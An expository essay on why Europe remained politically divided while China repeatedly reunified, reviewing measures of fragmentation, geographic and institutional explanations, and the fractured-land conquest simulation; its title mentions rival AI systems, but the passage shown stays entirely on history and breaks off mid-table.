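# Why Europe stayed divided and China reunified, and what could keep rival AI systems apart

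## The two patterns and how they are measured

About two thousand years ago, the Roman Empire and Han China, at opposite ends of Eurasia, were roughly equal in scale. Both later collapsed. In China, new dynasties reunified the empire after the Han fell in 220 CE and after each later breakdown, until the last dynasty fell in 1911. In Europe, nobody rebuilt anything like Rome, and many independent states have shared the continent ever since. Historians, economists and political scientists still disagree about why the two regions took such different courses.

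They disagree much less about the contrast itself. A single government ruled China for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered its last rival, to 1911. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) takes this count from earlier research and calls the record unparalleled in world history.

In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel applies a looser test by asking whether one power dominated the region. According to figures reproduced in a Marginal Revolution blog post on the book, also titled *Escape from Rome*, East Asia met this test in 68 percent of the years from 220 BCE to 1875. Europe had several powers in balance in 98 percent of the years from 1500 to 2000. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods, but Scheidel adds that the same balance prevailed in Europe at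 any time after the mature Roman Empire.

Scheidel also reports that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population and that no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is approximate. The book's opening chapter, reproduced on the e-book site Perlego, puts the Russian Empire's share in 1815 at a quarter.

### What counts as one state

A *polity* is an organisation that holds a near-monopoly of force over a territory, a definition Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take from the sociologist Max Weber. *Fragmentation*, sometimes called polycentrism, is the lasting division of a region among several independent polities. A *hegemon* is a polity strong enough to dominate all the others in its region.

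These definitions are hard to apply. The usual test case is the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German and neighbouring lands that lasted until 1806. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues would perhaps accept it as a single polity under Otto I in the tenth century, but most likely not under Francis I in the eighteenth. Treating the empire as one state or many greatly changes any count of European states. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) find 37 states in Europe in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, but add that the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained as many as 1,000. The geographer Jared Diamond, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Geography and Chinese History*, puts the European total at 1,000 "statelets" in the fourteenth century and 500 in 1500.

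Even by the low count, Europe had more states in 1300 than China had in total from the year 0 to 1800, when fewer than 80 states ruled all or part of it. The two areas that Ko and colleagues compare are close in size. China south of the Great Wall covers 2.8 million square kilometres, and Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste covers a little over 2.5 million.

A measure that gives tiny states little weight avoids part of the trouble. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use the Herfindahl index, which economists normally apply to the concentration of firms in a market. Used on states, it is a *unification index*:

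H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

N is the number of polities in the region, and each s is one polity's share of the region. The index is 1 when one polity holds the whole region and approaches 0 as the region splits into more and smaller polities.

If five states each hold 20 cells in a region of 100 equal cells, the index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one state holds 60 cells and 40 others hold one each, the index is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01², or 0.364. The second region has more states, but its index is higher because it is much closer to being ruled by a single state. The index is the chance that two cells picked at random, with the same cell allowed twice, have the same ruler. Its inverse is the number of equal-sized states that would produce the same index, which is five in the first case and about 2.7 in the second.

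Anyone computing the index must first decide what counts as a polity. Suppose the Holy Roman Empire covered a quarter of some region. It would add 0.0625 to the index if counted as one polity, but only about 0.00006 if counted as a thousand equal statelets. The index therefore depends a good deal on whether the emperor ruled the statelets, and very little on whether there were 500 or 1,000 of them.

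The choice between measuring land and measuring population also matters. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measure shares of land, while Scheidel prefers shares of population because some very large empires were nearly empty. Russia in 1815 held half of Europe's land and a quarter of its people, so it would contribute 0.25 to an index of land but 0.0625 to an index of population. (Scheidel's Europe extends far to the east and is about four times the size of the one Ko and colleagues use.) However, nobody recorded most of the population figures, so they have to be estimated. Scheidel calls the estimates a very rough guide. He thinks they are good enough to distinguish a third of a region's population from more than half, but not to distinguish values a few percentage points apart.

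Allowing for that margin, a region whose largest polity holds 20 percent of the population cannot score above 0.2 on the index, and a region whose largest polity holds 80 percent scores at least 0.64, however the rest of the population is divided.

### How much of Chinese history was unified

The Chinese figures depend just as heavily on definitions. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *How Tilly’s State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, follows the historian Ge Jianxiong in counting the years when a central government effectively controlled a fixed territory. For the largest territory held by the Qing, the last dynasty, the count is 81 years, from 1759 to 1840. For the smaller area that Qin held in 214 BCE, which includes the main farming regions, the count is 991 years up to 2000. Of those, 51 fall after 1949, which leaves 940 for the imperial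 era.

| Count | Region and period | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues | China, 221 BCE–1911 | One government | 1,142 years (54%) |
| Ko and colleagues | China south of the steppe, 0–1800 | One government | 1,008 years (56%) |
| Scheidel | East Asia, 220 BCE–1875 | One dominant power | 68% of years |
| Hui, Qin territory | China, 221 BCE–1911 | Effective central control | 940 years (44%) |
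| Hui, largest Qing territory | China, 221 BCE–1911 | Effective central control | 81 years (4%) |

Much of the spread comes from a few hard cases. The Tang dynasty lasted from 618 to 907, but Ge counts only 125 years of it as unified, ending in 755, when a rebellion left the empire in the hands of semi-autonomous warlords. Scheidel treats an empire as unified until an openly independent polity appears on its territory, which would count a good part of the later Tang as unified. The Song dynasty is hard to classify because it governed most of China's farmland from 960 but never all of it. Chen and Ma (2023), in *States and Wars*, count a 364-year period of division that starts in 907 and runs through the Song. For the same era, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list only 907–960 and 1127–1279 as periods of division.

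Nobody disputes the longest period of division, the roughly three and a half centuries after the Han. Chen and Ma count 45 regimes in that period, ten of them with capitals north of the Great Wall. The later division involved fewer and larger rivals, and after the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century unity became nearly permanent. An average over two millennia therefore doesn't show that China became more unified over time.

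Hui also objects to the habit of projecting present-day unity onto the past. *Zhongguo*, the modern Chinese name for China, originally meant "central states" in the plural, but Chinese grammar does not distinguish plural from singular. The habit also has a political side. *The Great Unity Debate*, by Elliott, Ge and colleagues, describes how Xi Jinping presented the indivisibility of the land as a lesson of Chinese civilisation in 2023, although the territory changed greatly from one dynasty to the next. The 81-year figure is useful mainly as a warning against this habit. It measures how rarely anyone held Tibet, Mongolia and Xinjiang along with the Chinese interior, and is weak evidence of whether the interior itself tended to reunite.

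Europe has exceptions too. In *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, Turchin (2020) points out that the Carolingian Empire, Napoleonic France and the Third Reich each united large parts of the continent, comparable in size to Chinese empires. Scheidel measures population and finds a modest recovery under Charlemagne around 800, a barely visible one under the Ottonian emperors two centuries later, and brief blips under Napoleon and Hitler. The two descriptions are compatible, and duration matters more here than the choice of measure. Ko and colleagues note that no empire after Rome held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades. Turchin accepts that the two regions differ, and describes the difference as a divergence over time, with periods of disunity growing shorter in China and periods of unity growing shorter in Europe.

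### Three questions

"Why was Europe fragmented?" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from running them together.

One of the three questions is why large states break up. Scheidel finds it the least interesting, since every empire that did not become a nation state broke up at some point. Chinese dynasties did too, so whatever brought down Rome cannot explain why Europe stayed divided while China reunified unless it continued after Rome fell.

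Another question is why a region, once divided, stays divided. Europe and China differ in this respect. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Mark Koyama describes Scheidel's puzzle as why a large-scale empire arose only once in European history but such empires kept recurring elsewhere in Eurasia.

The last topic, what division did to economic growth, falls outside an inquiry into why the division lasted. Scheidel argues that the absence of a second Rome was the most important precondition of the Industrial Revolution, and many scholars debate the point. The same obstacles to conquest could have kept Europe divided whether division made Europeans rich or poor. Wealth did help small states such as Venice pay for their own defence, and so survive, but explaining that doesn't require a theory of industrialisation.

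Scholars also differ on which region is the exception. Scheidel compares Europe with China, South Asia and the Middle East, finds that large empires returned in all three, and concludes that Europe is the outlier. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, Turchin has argued that China's early and persistent unity is what needs explaining. The choice affects what counts as evidence. With only two cases, hundreds of differences could pass for the cause, and Turchin objects that nobody can test explanations that rest on a feature unique to Europe. A good explanation should also help explain India, Southeast Asia or the steppe.

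### Kinds of cause

Scheidel divides causes into proximate and ultimate ones, a distinction Turchin traces to evolutionary science. Proximate causes are the immediate workings of politics, such as how rulers taxed, who controlled the soldiers, and what people believed about legitimate rule. Ultimate causes are the conditions that shaped those workings over centuries, chiefly geography and ecology. For example, a medieval king might have failed to conquer his neighbours because his nobles would not pay for an army. This proximate cause does not explain why kings in one region kept ending up in that position while emperors in another did not. Geography might explain that difference. Both explanations can be true, so evidence of weak taxation is not evidence against geography.

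Causes at one level can also become independent of causes at another. Chen and Ma argue that China's ideology and institutions of unity developed within its geography, then outlasted the geographic causes and became self-fulfilling. If they are right, even a complete account of the terrain would not fully explain what held later dynasties together.

A second distinction is between structural and contingent explanations. A structural explanation is based on lasting conditions that made an outcome likely across many possible histories, while a contingent one is based on events that could easily have gone otherwise, such as a battle, a marriage or the appointment of an able minister. Hui rejects the idea that China was destined to become a unified empire and regards Europe's division as highly contingent. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take a middle position, in which structure sets the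 odds and chance decides each war. Scheidel distinguishes the two by looking for the smallest plausible change to past events that would have produced a different result. If no small change would have done so, the outcome was robust. This method depends on the historian's judgement of what was plausible, and Turchin would trust such exercises only when they are based on an explicit mathematical model.

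The rival explanations have roots in the eighteenth century. Ko and colleagues trace the tradition of crediting Europe's success to its division back to Montesquieu. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite David Hume, in 1752, for the view that Europe's terrain hindered early states and left the continent fragmented. In Diamond's version, the best known today, mountains and indented coasts divided Europe, while China had no comparable barriers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add the location of good farmland, which formed one large block in north China and several scattered ones in Europe. Turchin, like Ko and colleagues, sees the main cause as the steppe, the grassland whose mounted nomads threatened China far more than western Europe. The economic historian Philip Hoffman emphasises military rivalry, a long tournament of wars that eliminated the polities unable to compete. Chen and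 Ma emphasise the belief in a single legitimate ruler and the system of appointed officials who governed on that ruler's behalf. Hui argues that Qin defeated the alliances against it through deeper reforms and more ruthless stratagems than its rivals managed. China's early unifiers may also just have been luckier or more skilled than those who tried to unify Europe.

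## Mountains, coasts and rivers

Terrain is the easiest of these causes to check against a map. In *Disunity is strength* (Prospect, 1997), Diamond compares the islands, coasts, mountains and rivers of Europe and China, and concludes that each made Europe harder to keep united. Diamond's book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, published the same year, makes the same argument.

Britain and Ireland are big enough to have kept their own languages and governments, and Britain is close enough to the mainland to have become a major European power. China has no similar islands near its coast. Taiwan and Hainan are each less than half the size of Ireland, and Japan is so far out that it stayed much more isolated from the mainland than Britain did. Europe also has five large peninsulas (Greece, Italy, Iberia, Denmark, and Norway with Sweden), and each developed its own languages and governments. China's coast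 is smoother, and only one peninsula, Korea, became important separately.

The Alps, the Pyrenees, the Carpathians and the mountains along Norway's border divide mainland Europe. Diamond considers China's ranges east of the Tibetan plateau less of a barrier. The Yangtze and the Yellow River cross China's heartland through fertile valleys, and travel between the two is fairly easy. The Rhine and the Danube are shorter and connect less of Europe. In his talk *How to Get Rich*, Diamond adds that Europe's big rivers flow outward in different directions, while China's two flow in parallel across low land, where canals soon joined them.

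As a result, Diamond argues, China had two very productive areas that gradually merged into one *core region*, a compact, productive and connected area from which a state can grow. Europe had many scattered cores, none big enough to dominate the others for long. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call this condition *fractured land*. In the narrow sense, the term means land split up by mountains, seas or climate, while the broad sense also includes land whose fertile areas are scattered. Diamond relies on both senses, but critics have mostly attacked the narrow one.

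In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) reports the physicist David Cosandey's explanation of why an indented coast should matter. In his account, invading by sea was difficult before modern times, so a state that filled a peninsula could put its troops and fortresses at the neck and spend little on the rest of its border. It also had cheap transport by water. Such states would have had an advantage over rivals with long land borders, and Europe had more places for them to form.

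*A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010) expresses a similar idea mathematically. In the model, a state's military power grows with its area but shrinks as its border gets longer and farther from the centre. Successful states expand until the added burden of defending the border outweighs the gain from further conquest. Coastal points on the border add less to this burden than inland points because the model multiplies their contribution by a weight, κ, smaller than 1. This discount is an assumption, so the model can't be used to test whether coasts really were easier to defend.

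### Hoffman's measurements

Hoffman set out to check these claims with geographic data that two Caltech students, Lili Yang and Eric Schropp, had assembled.

| Measure | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Land above 1,000 metres | 33.28% | 6.28% |
| Land with a slope over 15 degrees | 30.93% | 2.71% |
| Land the World Bank classes as mountainous | 37.40% | 10.60% |
| Area of the landmass divided by area of its convex hull | 0.68 | 0.60 |
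| Chance that a line between two points on land crosses the shore | 0.06 | 0.41 |

China is more mountainous than Europe, excluding Russia, by every definition. The gap is even wider for slope than for elevation, at more than eleven to one. Slope is also closer to what would have slowed an army or a cart, since a high plateau can be flat and easy to cross. The result doesn't depend on counting Tibet. Hoffman's elevation and slope figures leave out Tibet, Qinghai, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, which gives roughly the China of the Tang and Ming dynasties. The World Bank figure covers modern China, but Hoffman reports that removing those four provinces would not make Europe the more mountainous of the two.

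The coastline figures support Diamond and Cosandey. A convex hull is the smallest shape without indentations that contains a landmass, like a rubber band stretched around it. What Hoffman calls the degree of concavity is the area of the land divided by the area of the hull, and it is lower for a more irregular coast. A square island 10 kilometres on each side scores 1. If it has a bay 4 kilometres wide that reaches 5 kilometres inland, 80 square kilometres of land remain inside a hull of 100, and the score falls to 0.8.

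For the other coastal measure, Schropp estimated how often a straight line between two points on land would cross the shore. The result also depends on how far the land extends inland, so Schropp gave both regions artificial interiors of equivalent depth. About 6 lines in 100 cross the shore in China, compared with 41 in Europe. The difference is much larger than for concavity, perhaps because a long, narrow sea takes up little area but interrupts many lines. The Adriatic, for example, lies across almost every direct route between Italy and the Balkans.

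Hoffman accepts that Europe's coast is more jagged but denies that this kept Europe divided. If peninsulas were easy to defend, they should have become unified states early, but Italy did not unite until 1870, and Iberia still contains two countries. By the same reasoning, the irregular parts of China's coast should have produced breakaway states. Hoffman's main objection is that invasion by sea was common and often worked. Muslim forces took Sicily and much of Iberia with the help of amphibious raids. Vikings set up colonies in several parts of Europe, and their descendants conquered England in 1066 and Sicily by 1091. The naval historian N.A.M. Rodger, whom Hoffman cites, counts eight successful invasions of England between 1066 and 1485. A coastal state therefore had to guard its whole shoreline or keep a navy, so a narrow land border did not make it easier to defend.

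This is strong evidence against Cosandey, whose argument depends on cheap defence. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that seas kept states apart, because landing an army is easier than ruling a country from across the water for generations. Henry Tudor landed in 1485, took the English throne and governed from England, so his invasion replaced the king without merging England into a larger state. Italy's late unification is also less of a problem for Diamond than for Cosandey. Diamond's argument requires that Italy was hard for outsiders to absorb, which could be true even while it was divided into small states.

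### Seas and rivers as connections

Turchin challenges Diamond on that condition. Rome fed about a million people with grain shipped from Egypt and North Africa, and could not have built its empire without the Mediterranean. The Baltic also connected the lands around it. After Rome fell, the Byzantines and then the Ottomans ruled land on several sides of the Mediterranean, and Spain controlled Italy for centuries. Turchin regards today's map, with a separate country on each peninsula, as historically unusual.

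There is a similar disagreement about rivers. Diamond and Turchin both note that Europe's rivers flow in many directions and China's mostly from west to east, but they draw opposite conclusions. Diamond argues that no river system unites Europe. Turchin replies that Europe's rivers let people move goods both north–south and east–west, while in China moving bulky goods between north and south was very hard. The Chinese eventually solved the problem with the Grand Canal, which is 1,776 kilometres long, but Turchin points out that political unification made the canal possible, not the other way round. The Sui dynasty, which reunified China in 589, built the first complete version early in the seventh century.

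The Grand Canal cannot have caused the first unification in 221 BCE or the one in 589, because it was built after both. It could have helped later ones, since a canal built by one dynasty can still carry grain and soldiers for the next. Earlier governments may therefore have created part of China's later connectedness.

Rivers might also favour large states through irrigation, since one government can plan waterworks for a whole valley. Hoffman is sceptical of this too. People in southern China began irrigation projects before there was an empire, and in much of the country local communities built and maintained the works. Europe's rivers also gave rulers a reason to unite. Tolls were an important source of revenue, and one prince's tolls could reduce the traffic that others taxed. A single ruler of the whole river could therefore have collected more in total, but nobody managed to take advantage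 of this.

### Where the mountains are

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues accept Hoffman's figures on mountains but argue that the total matters less than the location. Imagine a square region of 100 equal cells. If mountains fill one column of ten cells near the middle, the region is 10 percent mountainous and has two separate lowlands, one of 40 cells and one of 50. If mountains fill the three columns along the western edge, the region is 30 percent mountainous but has a single open lowland of 70 cells. The more mountainous region is the easier one to unite. (A percentage of mountainous land misses a thin range in the middle of a continent for the same reason that concavity misses a narrow sea.)

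The real maps partly fit this picture. The Pyrenees and the Alps lie between France and the farmland of Spain and Italy. China's most mountainous areas are in the south and west, and the Central Plain around the Yellow River, where early unification began, is flat apart from the Taishan range in Shandong and the Dabie range in Anhui. Diamond's talk was also about location, since it described China as having no ranges that cut across it. On this reading, Hoffman disproved the claim that Europe is more mountainous, but not the claim that its mountains are located where they divide the land more.

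In *European Political Boundaries as the Outcome of a Self-Organizing Process*, Weese (2016) computed which borders Europe would have if the size of countries depended on a trade-off between the savings from being large and the difficulty of governing varied areas. Weese found that the "natural borders" that lead to certain arrangements of states do not have to be particularly extreme.

However, the North European Plain is a problem for the argument from location. It runs from south-western France through Germany and Poland into Russia, and Turchin sees no significant barrier to armies anywhere along it. Russian and German forces have taken Paris, and Polish and French forces have taken Moscow, yet none of these conquests led to lasting unification. Mountains and seas could explain why Spain, Italy, Britain and Scandinavia stayed outside a northern empire, but not why France, Germany and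 Poland never united.

China reunified despite its mountains. They cut off Sichuan and the south from the north, and they surround the area around Xi'an, the base of the Qin and the capital of many later dynasties. Some Chinese historians think rulers based there unified the country because the mountains gave them a safe place from which to expand. If so, mountains can also help a conqueror by protecting one contender while it fights the others in turn. Hoffman agrees that Switzerland could not have stayed autonomous without the Alps, and objects only to treating geography as a sufficient explanation.

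### Whether borders follow the terrain

*Geography and State Fragmentation* (Kitamura and Lagerlöf 2020) divides Europe and its surroundings into grid cells and records which cells contained borders between sovereign states from 1500 until today. Borders tended to lie in rugged and mountainous terrain, near rivers, and in rainy places. The finding about rivers complicates Diamond's picture of them as links. Boats can travel easily along a river, but armies have trouble crossing it, so it can connect the towns along it and still make a convenient frontier.

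In a follow-up, *Cities, Conflict, and Corridors* (2021), Kitamura and Lagerlöf tested whether barriers hindered armies. They collected 685 battles fought between 1525 and 1913 by 11 pairs of great powers, and divided the map into 1,450 cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. For each pair of powers, they drew the shortest line between the two capitals, with a margin of 50 kilometres. Battles tended to occur close to this line, except where it crossed seas, mountains or marshes. France and Russia, with mostly open land between them, fought near the direct route. France and Britain often fought far from it, in places such as Ireland and Spain, although London and Paris are about 400 kilometres apart.

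The authors explain the connection to state size with a small model. Two states place their capitals on a line of length 1 and divide the land at the midpoint between them. Each wants more territory, which it gets by moving its capital towards its rival's, but each also wants to be hard to reach. If d is the distance between the capitals and g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the terrain separates them, the effective military distance is

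E = d^(1−g)

and each state's payoff is E^β × X, where X is its share of the land and β is the weight it puts on safety. When both states choose their best location, d = β(1 − g), so capitals stand closer together when the terrain protects them better. The states can instead unite and split the land equally, without any danger from each other, but their elites then lose S, the value they place on independence.

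Suppose β is 0.5 and S is 0.12. When terrain separates the states moderately (g = 0.5), the capitals are 0.25 apart and each state's payoff from staying separate is about 0.35. Uniting gives each 0.38, so they unite. When terrain separates them more (g = 0.8), the capitals are only 0.1 apart, but their effective distance rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. Staying separate is now worth about 0.40, so the states remain independent. The result requires some restrictions on the numbers, because stronger barriers also draw the capitals together, which could in principle cancel the added safety.

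The data mostly fit the model. In 1800, pairs of European capitals were closer together when seas or marshes lay between them, though the evidence for mountains was less clear. Among pairs of cities the same distance apart, those with more seas, mountains or marshes between them were less likely to belong to the same state in 1900. Kitamura and Lagerlöf found similar patterns among cities that already existed in 800, before most modern states had formed.

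Some borders may follow terrain more because it separated languages than because it hindered armies. Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2025), in *Shaping states into nations*, argue that nationalism has pushed European borders towards ethnic boundaries since the nineteenth century. If mountains and seas had kept peoples apart long before, a border could follow a mountain range in 1900 because people on each side spoke different languages. Terrain would still be an ultimate cause of the border, but not because it helped with military defence.

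A more serious limitation is that the location of borders is weak evidence about the number of states. If European rulers failed to conquer one another because they could not raise enough taxes, their borders would probably still have settled where the ground was easiest to defend. Computer simulations have the same problem. *Stochastic cellular automaton model of culture formation* (2023) reproduces stable borders in Europe's mountains and unstable ones on the northern plain, but its design already makes borders more likely in mountains and along rivers. Hoffman notes that mountains may also have influenced the boundaries of China's provinces, which were divisions within a single state.

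India also weakens the case for explaining the difference by barriers alone. Diamond rates the Indian subcontinent as less connected than Europe, which should have made it harder to unite, yet large empires re-formed there and not in Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a computer model to test whether terrain can produce one state in China and many in Europe. They applied the same rules of conquest to both maps and counted the states that resulted.

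## How the fractured-land simulation works

The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues starts with the whole world divided into tiny independent polities. Neighbours fight, winners annex land, and border areas sometimes break away. Rulers in the model don't choose their wars, reform their armies or make alliances, so any difference it produces between China and Europe has to come from the map or from luck. In the simulation, China usually became one state and Europe stayed divided among several. The strength of this evidence depends on the model's rules, which are simple enough to follow by hand.

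### The map and the data

The simulation divides all the world's land except Antarctica into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres and an area of roughly 2,000 square kilometres. A healthy adult can walk 28 kilometres in a day on flat ground, so one hexagon is about as much land as a very simple Bronze Age polity could watch over and defend. "China" has 1,415 hexagons and "Europe" has 1,285, within the same boundaries that Ko and colleagues used. These regions are used only to count the results, and a state can grow across the edge of either one.

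Every cell has scores for three obstacles to conquest: ruggedness, heat and cold. Ruggedness is the standard deviation of elevation within the cell, so a high but flat plateau scores low. Heat and cold count because extreme temperatures make it hard to move large armies. The heat score is log(t − 21) where the average maximum temperature t is at least 22°C, and the cold score is log(9 − t) where the average minimum t is below 8°C. Outside those ranges, the corresponding score is zero. Because of the logarithm, each further degree of heat or cold adds less than the one before.

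Every cell also has a productivity, y, based on a database of potential crop yields from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. For each cell, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use whichever cereal would produce the most calories, out of those that grew on the same continent before Columbus. They chose cereals because early states relied on taxes paid in grain. In an earlier version of the model, from slides in August 2020, they measured productivity by estimated population in the year 0. Potential yields are a better choice, since a region's population partly depends on how well its rulers kept the peace, which is close to what the model is meant to explain. But the yields are modern estimates that use the climate of 1961–1990, so they miss some of the early advantage of river valleys that people later overfarmed or deforested.

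Farmers with primitive tools could easily work soil that rivers had deposited, and floods kept it fertile. To allow for that advantage, the simulation sets each cell's starting productivity to its potential yield multiplied by r, the share of its soil that is alluvial. Productivity then rises steadily until it reaches the full potential yield in the last period. If a cell has 10 percent alluvial soil and a potential yield half as high as the best cell in the world, its productivity starts at 5 percent of the world maximum and ends at 50 percent. Most cells have little or no alluvial soil, so the median cell starts near zero in both Europe and China. By the end, the median European cell is slightly more productive than the median Chinese one.

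### How a war starts

The simulation runs for 500 five-year periods, from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE, and starts with every hexagon as a separate polity. This assumption of complete division fits the starting date fairly well, because the great Bronze Age states of the Near East had recently collapsed. The Shang kings, however, had already made some progress towards unifying northern China. The simulation ends at the start of the age of ocean exploration, which soon connected the continents. Each period lasts five years because that is roughly the median length of many conflicts, and shorter periods would have required more computing.

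Each period begins with a draw for every cell. The chance that cell k gets into a border conflict is

α × y_k

where α is 1 divided by the productivity of the best cell in the world. A cell with half the maximum productivity therefore has a conflict in half of all periods, or once a decade on average. (No cell in Eurasia has one in every period, because the fifty most productive cells are all in Argentina and the United States.) The cell with 10 percent alluvial soil would have about one conflict per century at the start and one per decade at the end. It can also be drawn into conflicts that begin with its neighbours' draws.

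The assumption behind this rule is that rich land is worth fighting over. Soldiers expected plunder, and rulers wanted land that could support more taxpayers. Economists have long found war puzzling, because two rational rivals could divide the land according to their strength and avoid the losses of fighting. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that no higher authority could force either side to keep such a bargain, so each might prefer to strike first.

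A conflict affects only one of the cell's six sides. For an inland cell, the chance that a given neighbour is the adversary equals its share of the six neighbours' total productivity. If one neighbour has a productivity of 0.8 and the other five have 0.2 each, the fertile one has a 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, chance of being the adversary, and each of the others has an 11 percent chance. Adjacent fertile cells therefore fight each other often, while a fertile cell surrounded by poor land has its conflicts spread among several weak neighbours.

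Coastal cells follow a different rule. If l of a cell's six sides face land, the adversary is a land neighbour with probability l/6. It is a cell across the sea with probability

(6 − l)/6 × α_sea

where α_sea is 0.1. The overseas adversary can be any cell within six cells, or about 330 kilometres, which is enough to cross the English Channel or hop between Mediterranean islands. A cell with four sides on land would fight overland 67 percent of the time and overseas 3 percent of the time. In the remaining 30 percent, nothing happens. A coast therefore reduces the number of wars as well as making overseas wars harder to win.

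If the two cells in a conflict belong to the same polity, its government settles the dispute and the map stays the same. Otherwise, their two polities go to war.

### Who wins

The outcome of a war depends on a *contest function*, a formula that turns the resources of two rivals into their chances of winning. If polity i fights polity j, the chance that i wins is

P(i wins) = Y_i / [(Y_i + Y_j) × (1 + T)]

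Y is the total productivity of all the cells a polity owns. The total matters more than the average because a large poor state can overwhelm a small rich one. The paper's example is Estonia, which in 1939 had a higher income per head than the Soviet Union but could do almost nothing to resist annexation.

For each of the two cells in a conflict, the model adds up the scores for ruggedness, heat and cold, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The terrain term, T, is the higher of the two sums. The chance that neither side wins is T/(1 + T), which depends only on the terrain.

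Suppose one polity has resources of 60 and the other has 40.

| | Flat land (T = 0) | Rough land (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger polity wins | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Smaller polity wins | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Nobody wins | 0 | 0.67 |
| Larger polity's net expected gain | 0.20 cells | 0.067 cells |

The winner annexes only the cell that the loser was fighting over, so the larger polity's expected net gain per war, in cells, is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Rough terrain cuts this gain to a third. If each side's resources stayed about the same, the larger polity would need around 50 wars to gain ten cells on flat land and 150 on rough land. Rough terrain therefore slows its expansion, but it is still one and a half times as likely to win as its rival.

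Using the higher sum also lets a thin mountain range divide two plains. To cross a range one cell wide, a state must first capture a mountain cell by attacking from the flat cell next to it, then attack from the mountain cell to capture a flat cell on the far side. The mountains' terrain term applies to both wars. Mountain cells also tend to be poor, so conflicts over them are rare.

Taking one cell at a time is a simplification. Arab armies conquered the whole Sasanian Empire in Persia between 642 and 651, which could not happen under this rule. The authors think such conquests were unusual and most wars ended with smaller exchanges of territory.

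### Fighting several wars at once

A polity with several neighbours may fight more than one war in the same period, and it then divides its resources in proportion to the strength of its adversaries. If a polity with resources of 100 fights two others at once, one with 60 and one with 40, and neither has another war, it sends 60 against the first and 40 against the second. On flat land, it then has a 50 percent chance of winning each war. If it had fought them in different periods, its chances would have been 63 percent against the first and 71 percent against the second.

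Enemies who happen to attack a large state at the same time therefore weaken it much as an alliance would, although they cannot coordinate in the model. A state that can be attacked from many directions is worse off than one with the same resources and fewer neighbours, even if both are on a plain. The authors compare the rule to the position of Charles V, the sixteenth-century Holy Roman Emperor, who constantly had to decide how much to commit against each of his many enemies.

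The sea also weakens a state that owns land on both sides of a strait. The state can use all its resources on the side where it is fighting, but only a fraction σ, set at 0.33, of those on the other side. A state with 60 units of resources on the mainland and 30 on an island could use about 70 in a war on the mainland and 50 in a war on the island. An overseas province is therefore less useful than an adjacent province of the same size, and harder to defend.

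### Secession

Large states can also lose land without a war. In every period, each border cell, meaning a cell next to another polity's land, may break away. The authors wanted secession to be more likely where terrain makes it hard to suppress, where the state is large, and where its border is long compared with its interior. They therefore multiply the cell's own terrain term by the state's number of cells, N, and by the share of those cells on the border, B/N. The N cancels out, which leaves

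P(secession) = β × T × B

where β is 0.00001 and B is the number of border cells. Size therefore matters only because larger states usually have longer borders. A perfectly flat cell with a mild climate never secedes.

A state with a longer border loses more cells, because more cells can leave and each is more likely to do so. Suppose every border cell has a terrain term of 2. In a state with 60 border cells, each has a 0.12 percent chance of leaving per period, and the expected loss over 250 years is between three and four cells. With 120 border cells, each cell's chance doubles and the expected loss rises to about 14. In general, the expected loss grows with the square of the number of border cells.

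This makes a state's shape very important. A perfect hexagon of 1,261 cells, almost as large as Europe, would have only 120 border cells, but Europe is far less compact. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that a state covering all of Europe would have to annex about 90 cells, twice the area of Austria, every 250 years just to replace those that seceded. A state covering China would need about 22. Since losses grow with the square of the number of border cells, this fourfold difference suggests that a united Europe would have about twice as many border cells as a united China, if the terrain along both borders were similar.

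A state can also lose more than the cell that secedes. If a war or secession splits a state into disconnected pieces, each piece becomes a new state unless only a narrow sea lies between them. A state that reaches a distant plain through a single mountain pass would lose the whole plain if it lost the pass.

### Why states keep growing

Despite secession, large polities tend to get larger because conquered cells add to the resources for the next war. On flat land with equally productive cells, a single-cell polity has an even chance of beating a single-cell neighbour. If it wins, it has two cells and a two-thirds chance against the next single-cell neighbour. With three cells its chance is three-quarters, and with nine it is 90 percent. A nine-cell polity can also survive losing a war, because it still has eight cells, whereas a single-cell polity that loses disappears.

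Growth also makes the border easier to defend. A hexagonal state of 19 cells has 12 on its edge, and one of 331 cells has 60. The larger state has 17 times the resources but only five times as many border cells, so it has more resources for each one. Its interior cells no longer cause wars.

This feedback is much weaker between two large states of equal size. If each has 300 equally productive cells, a war changes the balance to 301 against 299, and the winner's chance of winning the next war rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. Either state would need a long run of luck to gain a decisive lead, and meanwhile both may be losing border cells and fighting other neighbours.

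The outcome therefore depends heavily on when each fertile area consolidates. If one does so early, its state meets smaller rivals and can absorb them one after another. States from separate areas that consolidate at about the same speed are roughly equal when they meet, and may stay that way for centuries. The total amount of rough or fertile land has little effect on which of these happens. The median terrain term is almost the same in both regions, 1.41 in China and 1.37 in Europe.

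### Where the numbers come from

The model has seven parameters, and the evidence behind them varies in quality.

| Parameter | What it controls | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Chance of conflict | 1 / highest productivity | Makes the chance 1 in the best cell |
| α_sea | Conflict across water | 0.1 | Share of sea battles on Wikipedia |
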